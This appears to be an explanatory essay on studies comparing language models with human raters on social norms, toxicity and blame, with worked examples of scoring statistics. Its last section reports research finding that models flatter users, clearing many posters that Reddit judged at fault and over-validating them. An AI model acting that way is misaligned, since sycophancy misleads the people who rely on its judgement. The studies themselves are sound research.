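Suppose the ratings of a scenario form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. People who know the mean rating exactly but report their own views would miss it by 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points, on average. A model whose errors form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point would miss by about 0.8 points on average. The model's average error would be half as large, even though the people know the norm better.

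Such a model would also beat practically everyone. Each participant's score is an average over 50 ratings, which evens out much of the luck, so most scores in this example would fall between 1.3 and 1.9, and hardly any would be near 0.8. A model that scores better than all 555 participants is therefore about what we should expect, even if they all knew the norms perfectly.

A spread of 2 points is also realistic. Strimling and colleagues report a typical standard error of 0.32 for their averages. With about 40 ratings per scenario, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40).

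The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that these ratings reflect a shared standard more than personal taste. Someone who gives belching in church a 0 presumably means that it is socially unacceptable, not just that they dislike it. If every rating is an estimate of the norm, its distance from the average is an error, and the comparison is fair.

This defence seems right for belching in church but less convincing for scenarios that divide people. The researchers cite work on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others in their group think. But that work relies on people's own views differing from their estimates of the group's. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) tests simulated people using a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, in which students rated how comfortable they were with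 drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. The students thought the average student was more comfortable than they were. Comfort isn't the same as appropriateness, so the study doesn't refute the defence. But it shows that people can have one rating for themselves and another for the group, and that the wording of the question determines which one they give.

We can't tell from the norms data which account is right, because ratings would scatter around the average either way. Asking each participant for both numbers would help, and Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people the same task as the models.

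The study does show that GPT-4.5's estimate was closer to average opinion than one American's opinion usually is. If one person's rating misses by 1.6 points, the average of *k* people's ratings misses by 1.6/√*k*, which is 0.72 for five people and 0.65 for six. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68, so it did about as well as a poll of five or six people. That's useful for anyone who can't afford a poll, but it's a much smaller claim than beating 555 people.

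### Giving both sides the same question

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed the mismatch in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, meaning rude or hateful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion.

One set of raters said whether they themselves found each comment toxic. On average, 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment, and the share of each group that called it toxic was the reference answer for that group. Other people, who hadn't seen those ratings, then estimated these shares, and so did the models.

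In the main comparison, which used three GPT models, a single estimate from a model was more accurate than a single estimate from a person for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object. The models were closer on average, and some of them overestimated the number.

So asking people the wrong question doesn't fully explain the advantage, which also depends on the model. The researchers tested models from several companies, the smallest with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the differences between them were large enough to reverse the result. The instructions also mattered. Adding definitions of toxicity generally helped OpenAI's two open-weight models, but adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 worse.

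*AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* also asked both people and models to predict how strongly the answers to two personality questions correlate. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. According to the study, though, people's predictions get more accurate when researchers take the median of a whole group, so a model that outperforms nearly every individual might still be less accurate than the group's median.

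### What averaging removes

Whether it does depends on why people's estimates are wrong, and Amin and colleagues split the error into three parts. The first is bias, *μ*, the amount by which a certain kind of judge is too high or too low on average. Individual estimates also deviate from that kind of judge's average. *V* is the variance of these deviations (the average of their squares), and *γ* is the correlation between the deviations of two judges, which is above zero if, say, they have read the same newspapers. If we average *k* estimates, the expected squared error is:

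*μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k*

Averaging doesn't change the bias. If people guess 10 points too low on average, then so will any average of their guesses.

The other two terms come from squaring the average of *k* deviations. The square contains *k* products of a deviation with itself, each worth *V* on average, and *k(k − 1)* products of two different judges' deviations, each worth *γV*. Dividing by *k²* gives:

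*(kV + k(k − 1)γV) / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k*

Only the last term has *k* in it, so only that term shrinks as more judges join. It contains the mistakes that judges make independently, which tend to cancel out. Shared mistakes stay in the average however many judges we ask.

Suppose Maria's colleagues estimate what percentage of the office would mind her eating lunch in a meeting. Their guesses are 10 points too low on average and have a standard deviation of 20 points, so *V* is 400. Their *γ* is 0.25. A model's guesses are 15 points too high on average, but its repeated answers have a standard deviation of only 4 points and vary independently of each other, so its *V* is 16 and its *γ* is 0.

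| Estimates averaged | People: bias + shared + reducible | People: total | Model: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 100 + 300 | 500 | 241 |
| 4 | 100 + 100 + 75 | 275 | 229 |
| 20 | 100 + 100 + 15 | 215 | 226 |

One answer from the model is more accurate than the average of up to seven colleagues' answers, but less accurate than the average of eight or more. Asking the model again hardly helps, because nearly all of its error is bias.

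The real estimates followed much the same pattern. Human accuracy improved quickly over the first few estimates and then levelled off, while repeated answers from one model added little. Mixing models from different companies brought modest gains, but the mixture often did no better than the best single model. The four models in the norms study also shared errors, with an average correlation of about 0.49 between them. If the errors were of similar size, averaging all four models would cut the typical error by only about a fifth.

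For the women's ratings, Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings, meaning women's own yes-or-no verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. That is similar to the five or six people in the norms study. But so few verdicts give only a very rough estimate of the percentage of the group who would call a comment toxic. When a comment splits the group evenly, the average of three to five verdicts typically misses the true share by 22 to 29 percentage points. When 90% would call it toxic, the average typically misses by 13 to 17 points. The models were thus about as accurate as a very small poll, and anyone who can recruit 50 women would still do better to ask them.

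Part of models' consistency probably comes from the training that turns a text-continuing program into an assistant. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, this training cut the variance from 0.033 to 0.001, which takes the standard deviation from about 18 percentage points to 3. But the average bias rose from about 1 point to 10. The drop in variance outweighs the added bias for a single answer, but it may not when many answers are averaged, since averaging would have removed most of the variance anyway.

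People predicted the ratings of another gender less accurately than those of their own, especially when women predicted men's. Amin and colleagues think that two mistakes reinforce each other. A man estimating how offensive women find a comment might think mainly of women he knows, who happen to be hard to offend, and guess 10 points too low. He might also judge the comment by his own standards and lower his estimate by another 5. The total error of 15 points gives a squared error of 225, compared with 125 if we squared the two mistakes separately and added them. The results fit this account, but the researchers couldn't measure the two mistakes separately, so it remains a hypothesis.

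### Narrower groups and other countries

Women and men are large groups that people write about often. To test narrower ones, Amin and colleagues used a dataset in which more than 100 raters judged the safety of each chatbot conversation. All 16 models did worse as the target group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates and then to Black and Latino female graduates. The models also generally made larger errors for rarer groups, such as Black raters compared with white raters.

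Nobody had asked people to estimate these groups' ratings, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the models. Part of the increase may come from the reference answers. If half of a group would call a conversation unsafe, the share among 100 raters will typically be off by 5 points, but among 10 raters it will be off by 16, and even a perfect model would be marked wrong by that amount. Narrower groups weren't always harder to predict, either. Several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

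A model can also have a low error without distinguishing between groups. Say that 80% of women and 70% of men find a comment toxic. A model that predicts 75% for both groups is off by only 5 points each time, but it misses the 10-point gap between them. The researchers therefore checked, for each comment, whether the gap that judges predicted between two groups matched the real one.

For the gaps between women and men, there was no clear difference in accuracy between people and the best models. For the gaps between men and non-binary people, predictions by members of those groups had a correlation of 0.31 with the real gaps and got the direction right for 68% of the comments. The correlation was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. With less reasoning, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people.

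This is probably the best evidence that members know something about their group that models don't, but it isn't strong. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the gaps. With 19 models in the comparison, one might well have fallen this far behind people by chance, although three would be more surprising.

Whole countries can be unfamiliar as well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), who also worked on the American study, used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four models to estimate each society's average ratings and compared the models' errors with those of people from that society. Each person's error was measured by comparing their own ratings with the average of the other respondents' ratings.

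| Model | Respondents beaten, average society | Lowest society | Highest society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 2% | 92% |

The respondents were again giving their own views, so the models had the same built-in advantage as in the American study. GPT-5.4 still did worse than most respondents in the average society. GPT-5, which was tested in both studies, did better than 99% of the Americans.

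Unfamiliar cultures can't be the whole explanation. Even in Western societies, GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on a scale 5 points wide, a proportionally larger error than in the American study, where it was off by the same amount on a scale 9 points wide. In the average society, the models exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour. GPT-5's ratings were spread about 1.6 times as widely as the respondents' averages.

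The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones, and their predictions only weakly matched which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33, when perfect knowledge would have given about 0.90. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar.

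Writing the question in the local language helped a little, but no model captured the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. About 70% of the respondents were students, so the sample wasn't representative. That doesn't seem to explain much of the models' error, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked specifically about students. PsyPost reports that models also overestimated how much Western nations care about moral values and underestimated how much other cultures do.

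Norms also change, and the models weren't good at identifying the direction of change. Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey with one from 20 years earlier and asked the models for estimates for both dates. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models were right for between 46% and 52%.

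### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often made models' estimates of a group's opinion worse, although it had helped models with the altered false-belief stories. They read the reasoning from some of the models and noticed that, instead of estimating how many people would call a comment toxic, the models kept applying the definition of toxicity and judging the comment themselves.

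One comment contained the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic. In fact, 89% did, so most evidently objected to the hostility regardless of its target.

Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, which helped models whose estimates had been too high. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 8B put the average at 79%, when the true figure was 63%, and reasoning brought its estimate closer. The estimates from Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano were already slightly too low without reasoning, at 61% and 59%, so lowering them made these models less accurate.

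### When a group's opinion settles the matter

Qwen3's argument about the target of the comment is one a person might make about whether a remark is really toxic, but it was a bad way to predict survey responses. This suggests that judging conduct and predicting how others will judge it are different skills, and that attempting one can make a model worse at the other.

For some conduct, the difference between average opinion and the right answer hardly matters. Whether it's polite to keep your shoes on in someone's home depends almost entirely on what people there expect, so a model that can predict those expectations can answer the question. Most scenarios in the norms studies are a bit like this, which makes them a favourable case for treating average opinion as correct.

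Suppose Maria is thinking of interrupting a meeting to say that a manager has been bullying Tom, and her colleagues would rate this 2 out of 9 because it would embarrass everyone. A model that predicts this rating can help Maria anticipate their reaction, but the prediction doesn't establish whether she should speak up.

An average can also hide disagreement within the group. If half of Maria's colleagues would give her lunch a 0 and the other half a 9, the average is 4.5, a rating none of them would give. The standard errors in the American study imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point for some scenarios and more than 3 points for others. Amin and colleagues also estimated only averages. They add that the people affected by some high-stakes decisions should take part in them, even if a model could predict what they would say.

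## How should a model be scored when human raters disagree?

Suppose ten colleagues judge whether it was rude of Maria to eat her lunch in a meeting, and six say it was. Researchers usually combine such answers into a pooled label, which is the majority, average or median (middle) answer. The pooled label is "rude", so a model that answers "fine" gets no point, even though four of the ten colleagues gave the same answer. Whether that is fair depends on why those four disagreed.

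### Why raters disagree

One of the four raters may have clicked "fine" without reading the question. Another may have assumed it was a lunch meeting, because the question didn't say. The other two may have understood the question and seen nothing wrong with eating while others talk. A majority vote counts all four answers as mistakes, although only the careless one clearly is.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings that help to distinguish these causes. Raters judged conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations for problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell an even split from a clear majority.

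When every rater rates every conversation, different causes of disagreement produce different patterns. Careless raters stand out because they answer oddly throughout, even on obvious cases. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. An unclear conversation should divide raters of every background. The raters also marked whether each conversation was comprehensible and on a topic they knew. If raters disagree because their values differ, those with similar experiences may tend to answer alike. The researchers therefore recruited people from several age and ethnic groups so that they could compare answers within and between groups.

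These patterns are only clues. Someone who calls all 350 conversations safe may sincerely think so, and two groups may differ because they understood the instructions differently. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, badly designed tasks and poor material. Asking the same people the same question a few weeks later would help, since a careless answer is more likely to change than a firm opinion.

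Agreement can also mislead when raters have seen a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 350 people produced 7,000 labels, some after seeing a model's suggestion. People often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall mix of labels, and models scored higher when they were evaluated against those labels. Raters therefore need to answer before they see what a model said.

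### Krippendorff's alpha

The share of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement. In this invented example, Ana and Ben judge five remarks from each of two meetings.

| Remark | Monday: Ana | Monday: Ben | Tuesday: Ana | Tuesday: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rude | Rude | Fine | Fine |
| 2 | Rude | Rude | Fine | Fine |
| 3 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 4 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
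| 5 | Rude | Fine | Rude | Fine |

They agree on four remarks out of five both times. But on Tuesday they called nearly everything fine, so they would have agreed on most remarks even if they hadn't been listening. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

The observed disagreement is 0.2 on both days. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from a day's ten will differ. Monday has five of each answer, so this probability is 2 × (5/10) × (5/9), or about 0.556, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.556 = 0.64. Tuesday has nine "fine" and one "rude", so the probability is 2 × (9/10) × (1/9) = 0.2, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0.

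Like kappa, alpha is 1 when raters agree completely, 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. For ratings on a scale, a version of alpha counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

The choice of measure can change the findings. In the DICES data, Latino raters agreed with one another the most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed the most when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Both results could be right if white raters gave one answer more often.

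### Only the model gets a steady target

Many studies measure how well a model agrees with the pooled label, then compare that with how well people agree with one another. This favours the model, because only the model is scored against the pooled label. Pooling cancels out many of the raters' individual quirks, so the pooled label is more stable than one person's answers.

Suppose the scores of six equally good raters correlate at 0.5 with one another, and their disagreements are random. If we secretly enter one of the raters as the "model", that person's scores will correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the other five. The study would report 0.65 for the model and 0.5 for people, and might conclude that the model was better than people.

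To make the comparison fair, researchers can score each person against the pooled label of the other raters. A person scored in this way is called a held-out rater. (Strimling and colleagues' study of social norms avoided this particular problem, since it scored each participant against the average too.)

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They used ratings of software texts rather than human behaviour, but the statistics work in the same way. In one set, nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of program code from 1 to 5. An earlier study had found that Mistral Large was the commercial model that best matched the students' ratings.

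Mistral Large's alpha with the students' median rating was 0.28, while the students' alpha with one another was 0.23, so the model seemed to be ahead. Its apparent lead came from being compared with a median, which is steadier than individual ratings. When He and colleagues scored each student against the median of the other eight, the students' alpha rose to 0.40. The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 could still be chance with so few pieces of code, so this doesn't establish that the students were better.

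The researchers also compared raters without pooling. Mistral Large's average alpha with a single student was 0.11, compared with 0.18 between two students. The students again agreed more with each other than with the model, though the difference was not statistically clear.

### Why models seem to shine on contested cases

Models can appear to do very well on the cases where people disagree most, which researchers sometimes analyse separately. He and colleagues found this with GPT-4-turbo, using short summaries of program code that three people had each rated for how well they covered the content. On summaries that got three different ratings, held-out raters had an alpha of about 0 with the others. GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for summaries of Java code and 0.41 for Python, in both cases 0.43 higher than the held-out raters' alpha.

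But picking cases by disagreement makes the people who disagreed look less accurate than they are. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara judge the same 100 remarks. Each judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Ana and Ben will disagree on 32 remarks on average, with only Ana right on 16 and only Ben right on the other 16.

| Judge | Right on all 100 remarks | Right on the 32 that Ana and Ben disagree about |
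|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% |
| Cara | 80% | 80% |

Cara is no more accurate than Ana or Ben. She looks better on the 32 remarks because each was included due to a mistake by Ana or Ben, while her own mistakes had no effect on which remarks we picked. Scoring agreement instead of correctness exaggerates her advantage further. Ana and Ben never agree with each other on these remarks, while Cara always agrees with one of them, as she would even if she chose her answers by tossing a coin.

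He et al. checked for this effect by putting each person in the model's place in turn and using the other two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries were contested. The person also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Its original lead of 0.43 is therefore not evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

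With more raters, researchers can use some people's ratings to identify the contested cases and the others' ratings for scoring. He and colleagues did this with commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On contested messages, GPT-4's lead was 0.24 when the researchers compared it with people's agreement with one another. The lead fell to 0.06 against held-out raters, and to 0.03 when one group of raters picked the messages and another scored them.

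Picking only unanimous cases favours the human raters. They agree perfectly by definition, so a model can't do better than them and will probably do worse. On the pieces of code that the students disputed least, Mistral Large was 0.27 behind the held-out raters. When that code was chosen without using the held-out raters' answers, the gap fell to 0.13 and was no longer statistically clear.

### Newer models on the same ratings

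He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Held-out raters did significantly better than all three models in all nine comparisons. The table shows five of these comparisons, and its last column gives the model that did best in the original study of each kind of text.

| What the judges rated | Held-out raters | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Best earlier model |
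|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary cover the Java code? | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Is the Java summary concise? | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Does the message say what changed? | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Does the message say why? | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Is the code readable? | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Surprisingly, the newer models often did worse than the older ones. One possible reason is that He and colleagues chose the instructions from the original studies that worked best with the earlier models, and reused them word for word. Instructions written for the newer models might have brought their judgements closer to the raters'.

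An AI system can also do better than people in a fair comparison. CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents rate a text and then negotiate a joint score, reached 0.52 on readability with GPT-5.4-mini, while the held-out students reached 0.40. CodeVisionary's lead became statistically clear when the researchers scored both against the same eight students. But its score combines several ratings, which may have given it an advantage over a single student.

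### A test for replacing raters

A researcher with thousands of remarks still to label may only want to know whether a model can take over the work. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding this, which needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Hold out one rater, such as Ana.
2. For each item, check whether Ana or the model agrees with more of the other raters.
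3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.
5. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's share is reliably higher than what is left of Ana's. If it is, the model wins against Ana.
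6. Repeat this with every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 items the model does better than Ana on 20, worse on 25 and equally well on 55. The model does at least as well as Ana on 75% of the items, and she does at least as well as the model on 80%. If Ana is an expert, the allowance lowers her share by 20 points to 60%, and the model's 15-point lead is large enough to count as a win. If she is a crowd worker, the allowance lowers her share by 10 points to 70%, and the model's 5-point lead could easily be chance.

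The model was slightly worse than Ana in both cases, so passing means that a model is good enough for the saving to be worthwhile. That is a reasonable basis for deciding how to label thousands of remarks, but it doesn't show that the model judges as well as people, let alone better. The allowance is also largest for experts, because their time costs the most, and theirs is the judgement we would usually trust most.

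For claims that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting the allowance to zero, using known right answers where they exist, and counting how many people the model beats. If a model scores 70 in an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Even without the allowance, the test rewards predicting the majority when the raters' answers are the only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge always gives the majority answer (or the average, for ratings on a scale). That judge ties with Ana if she is in the majority; otherwise, at least as many of the remaining raters gave the majority answer as gave hers, and usually more. A judge that predicted the majority perfectly would therefore do at least as well as every individual on every item, even when the minority was right.

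A model can also pass even if it gives every item the same mark. In one set of article summaries, the experts' majority gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top mark would have tied often enough to pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer marks in such cases.

The test was run on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed. Results depended heavily on what the models were asked to judge. For replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, all the models did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

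*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It takes three human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's and checks whether agreement (α) falls by more than 10% of the people's own disagreement (1 − α). Models passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset pairings, or in 47.3% when each model used the instructions that suited it best.

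The right answers are known for one of the datasets, a set of images, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, but people labelled 94% of these images correctly, and they may be much less reliable about someone's motives. Like any score against human labels, the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the raters share.

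The test also gives little information when raters hardly agree. In simulations, even random answers could pass when the raters' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The 350 DICES conversations have an alpha of 0.20, right at that threshold.

### Alternatives to a single label

The appropriate scoring method depends on why raters disagree. If some raters were careless, removing them and pooling the remaining ratings works well. If the question was unclear, rewriting it is best. But when raters differ in their values, a single label leaves out part of what the researchers set out to measure.

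Researchers could instead accept as correct any answer that at least 30% of raters gave, so both "rude" and "fine" would be right about Maria's lunch. This avoids penalising a model for a reasonable view, but the cut-off is arbitrary. Contested cases would also have little effect on the ranking, because almost any answer to them earns a point.

He and colleagues propose a score that handles contested cases more gradually. It compares the model's rating with each person's separately. For each item, let *P* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *M* the average distance between the model's rating and a person's, and *R* the same distance for a scorer who picks ratings at random. The item's weight *w* is *R − P*, or zero if that is negative, and the score over all items is:

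*score = Σ w(R − M) / Σ w(R − P)*

A random scorer gets 0 on average, and a judge whose ratings are as close to people's as people's are to one another's gets 1. Suppose three people all rate one remark 5 and rate another 4, 4 and 3, and the model gives both remarks a 4. If the random scorer picks each rating from 1 to 5 equally often, *P*, *M* and *R* are 0, 1 and 2 for the first remark, and 0.67, 0.33 and 1.33 for the second. The weights are 2 and 0.67, so the score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60.

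A remark that people rated 1, 3 and 5 would get no weight, because those ratings are further apart than random ones. This is sensible if the disagreement is noise, but if it reflects differences in values, the score leaves out the cases that divide people most.

Researchers can preserve information about disagreement by scoring a model on the whole distribution of answers. Suppose 50% of raters call Maria's lunch fine, 40% slightly rude and 10% very rude, and a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%. Adding up the differences and halving the total gives an error of 20 percentage points. A model that puts 100% on "fine" matches the most common answer but has an error of 50 points. In *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) made an early comparison of this kind between GPT's distributions of opinion and people's on four subjective datasets.

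This method needs many raters per item, since five people can't show whether opinion is split 50–40–10. Asking the model for the percentages is also better than repeatedly asking for its own verdict, because an assistant's repeated answers may vary far less than people's opinions, as the Gemma 3 results on toxic comments suggest.

A distribution shows how many people object but not who they are, so some researchers report results by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) does this with ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. Men found the comments slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5), and age made a bigger difference. For example, raters under 30 gave the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" a 5, while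 most of those aged 50 and over gave it a 1.

GPT-5.2 reproduced these differences poorly. Its estimates of how people aged 50 and over rated the comments' offensiveness were off by more than 24 percentage points with each of three kinds of instructions. Telling it to answer as a member of the group produced the largest error, 28.4 points. Combining its ratings with a sample of human ratings, including about 26 from people in that age group, reduced the error to about 5 points.

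Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in the DICES data. Four models passed the researchers' test when the human answers came from the whole pool of raters: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latino raters. The test may have been stricter for that group, because its members agreed with one another unusually well and the test's margin shrinks as agreement rises.

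Group averages are also pooled labels, so they too can hide disagreement. One rater in their early fifties gave the comment about women's studies a 5, as the youngest raters did.

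## Can a model be better at deciding who is to blame?

Suppose Maria walks out while Tom is giving a presentation, and Tom tells the whole office she was rude. No one can look up which of them was in the wrong, so if someone says a model judges quarrels like this better than people do, we need to know what "better" means.

Most studies take "better" to mean agreeing with the verdict of a crowd. It could also mean giving answers that readers approve of, following a rule more faithfully, or ignoring details that shouldn't matter, such as which of the two people involved tells the story. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

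### Agreeing with a crowd

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with verdicts and vote for the replies they like. This gives researchers thousands of real conflicts, each with a verdict.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 4,000 of these posts. The top-voted reply blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the rest. One poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. A Reddit user replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

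The table shows how five of the models did when they could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". The last column is calculated from the two columns after the model's name.

| Model | At-fault posters blamed | Other posters cleared | Agreement with Reddit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 72% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 86% | 71% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 85% | 70% | 1.2 |
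| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 53% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 79% | 57% | 0.4 |

GPT-4o was the best of the five models at telling apart the people Reddit had blamed and those it had cleared, but it blamed fewer than half of the people Reddit had blamed. Gemini blamed most of them, but it also blamed 47% of the people Reddit had cleared. How often each model agrees with Reddit therefore depends heavily on the mix of posts. Earlier research found that the forum clears posters more often than it blames them. If the forum blamed only one poster in four, GPT-4o would agree with it on about 83% of posts and Gemini on about 60%.

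The researchers also asked GPT-4o for direct advice, "even if critical". It then blamed 59% of the at-fault posters and cleared 90% of the others, which raised its agreement with Reddit to 75%. Its sensitivity stayed at about 1.5, so the request seems to have made the model stricter without making it better at telling at-fault posters from the others.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for humans.

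That figure is 0% because the researchers picked only posts with a verdict of "at fault". A single person reading the same 2,000 posts would surely have cleared some of the posters. Neither study reports how often one person agrees with the top-voted reply, so there is no human baseline like the one held-out raters provide. The results show that most of these models were more lenient than the forum, but not that they were worse than a typical person.

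The forum isn't a neutral standard either. In a 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that the human responses probably reflect American norms.

### Hearing the other side

Reddit users and models are both at a disadvantage here because they get only one side of the story. Maria might ask whether she was wrong to leave a meeting that had run 20 minutes over. Tom, who was presenting, might ask whether he was wrong to be upset when she walked out on a presentation he had spent a week preparing. Both accounts could be true, but each leaves out the detail that helps the other person. If a model and Reddit users agree about Maria's account, both could still be unfair to Tom.

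Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the narrator changes in the later version of their study, *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had cleared the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, and asked 11 models for a verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

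The researchers call this moral sycophancy, where sycophancy means agreeing too much with the user or flattering them. They argue that people, whatever their values, would side with only one of the narrators, but they did not test any people on both versions.

It's also possible for neither person to be at fault. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her coworkers for a much-needed evening. A reasonable person could forgive both of them, but the models had no way to answer that nobody was to blame.

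The test also favours harsh models, since one that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of 0%. Harshness may partly explain Gemini's low rate, because it blamed many innocent posters in the earlier test.

One of the researchers' experiments suggests that flattery isn't the main cause. They reworded the posts in the third person, so that the model was judging a stranger instead of the user. If flattery were the main cause, this should have made a big difference. But the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 67% to 68%.

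The rewording did change the tone of the replies. On posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, GPT-4o originally offered emotional validation 76 percentage points more often than people did, and the rewording cut that gap to 32 points. So flattery seems to affect how models talk to the user more than it affects their verdicts. The verdicts may depend more on hearing only one side of the story, or on a general reluctance to blame anyone.

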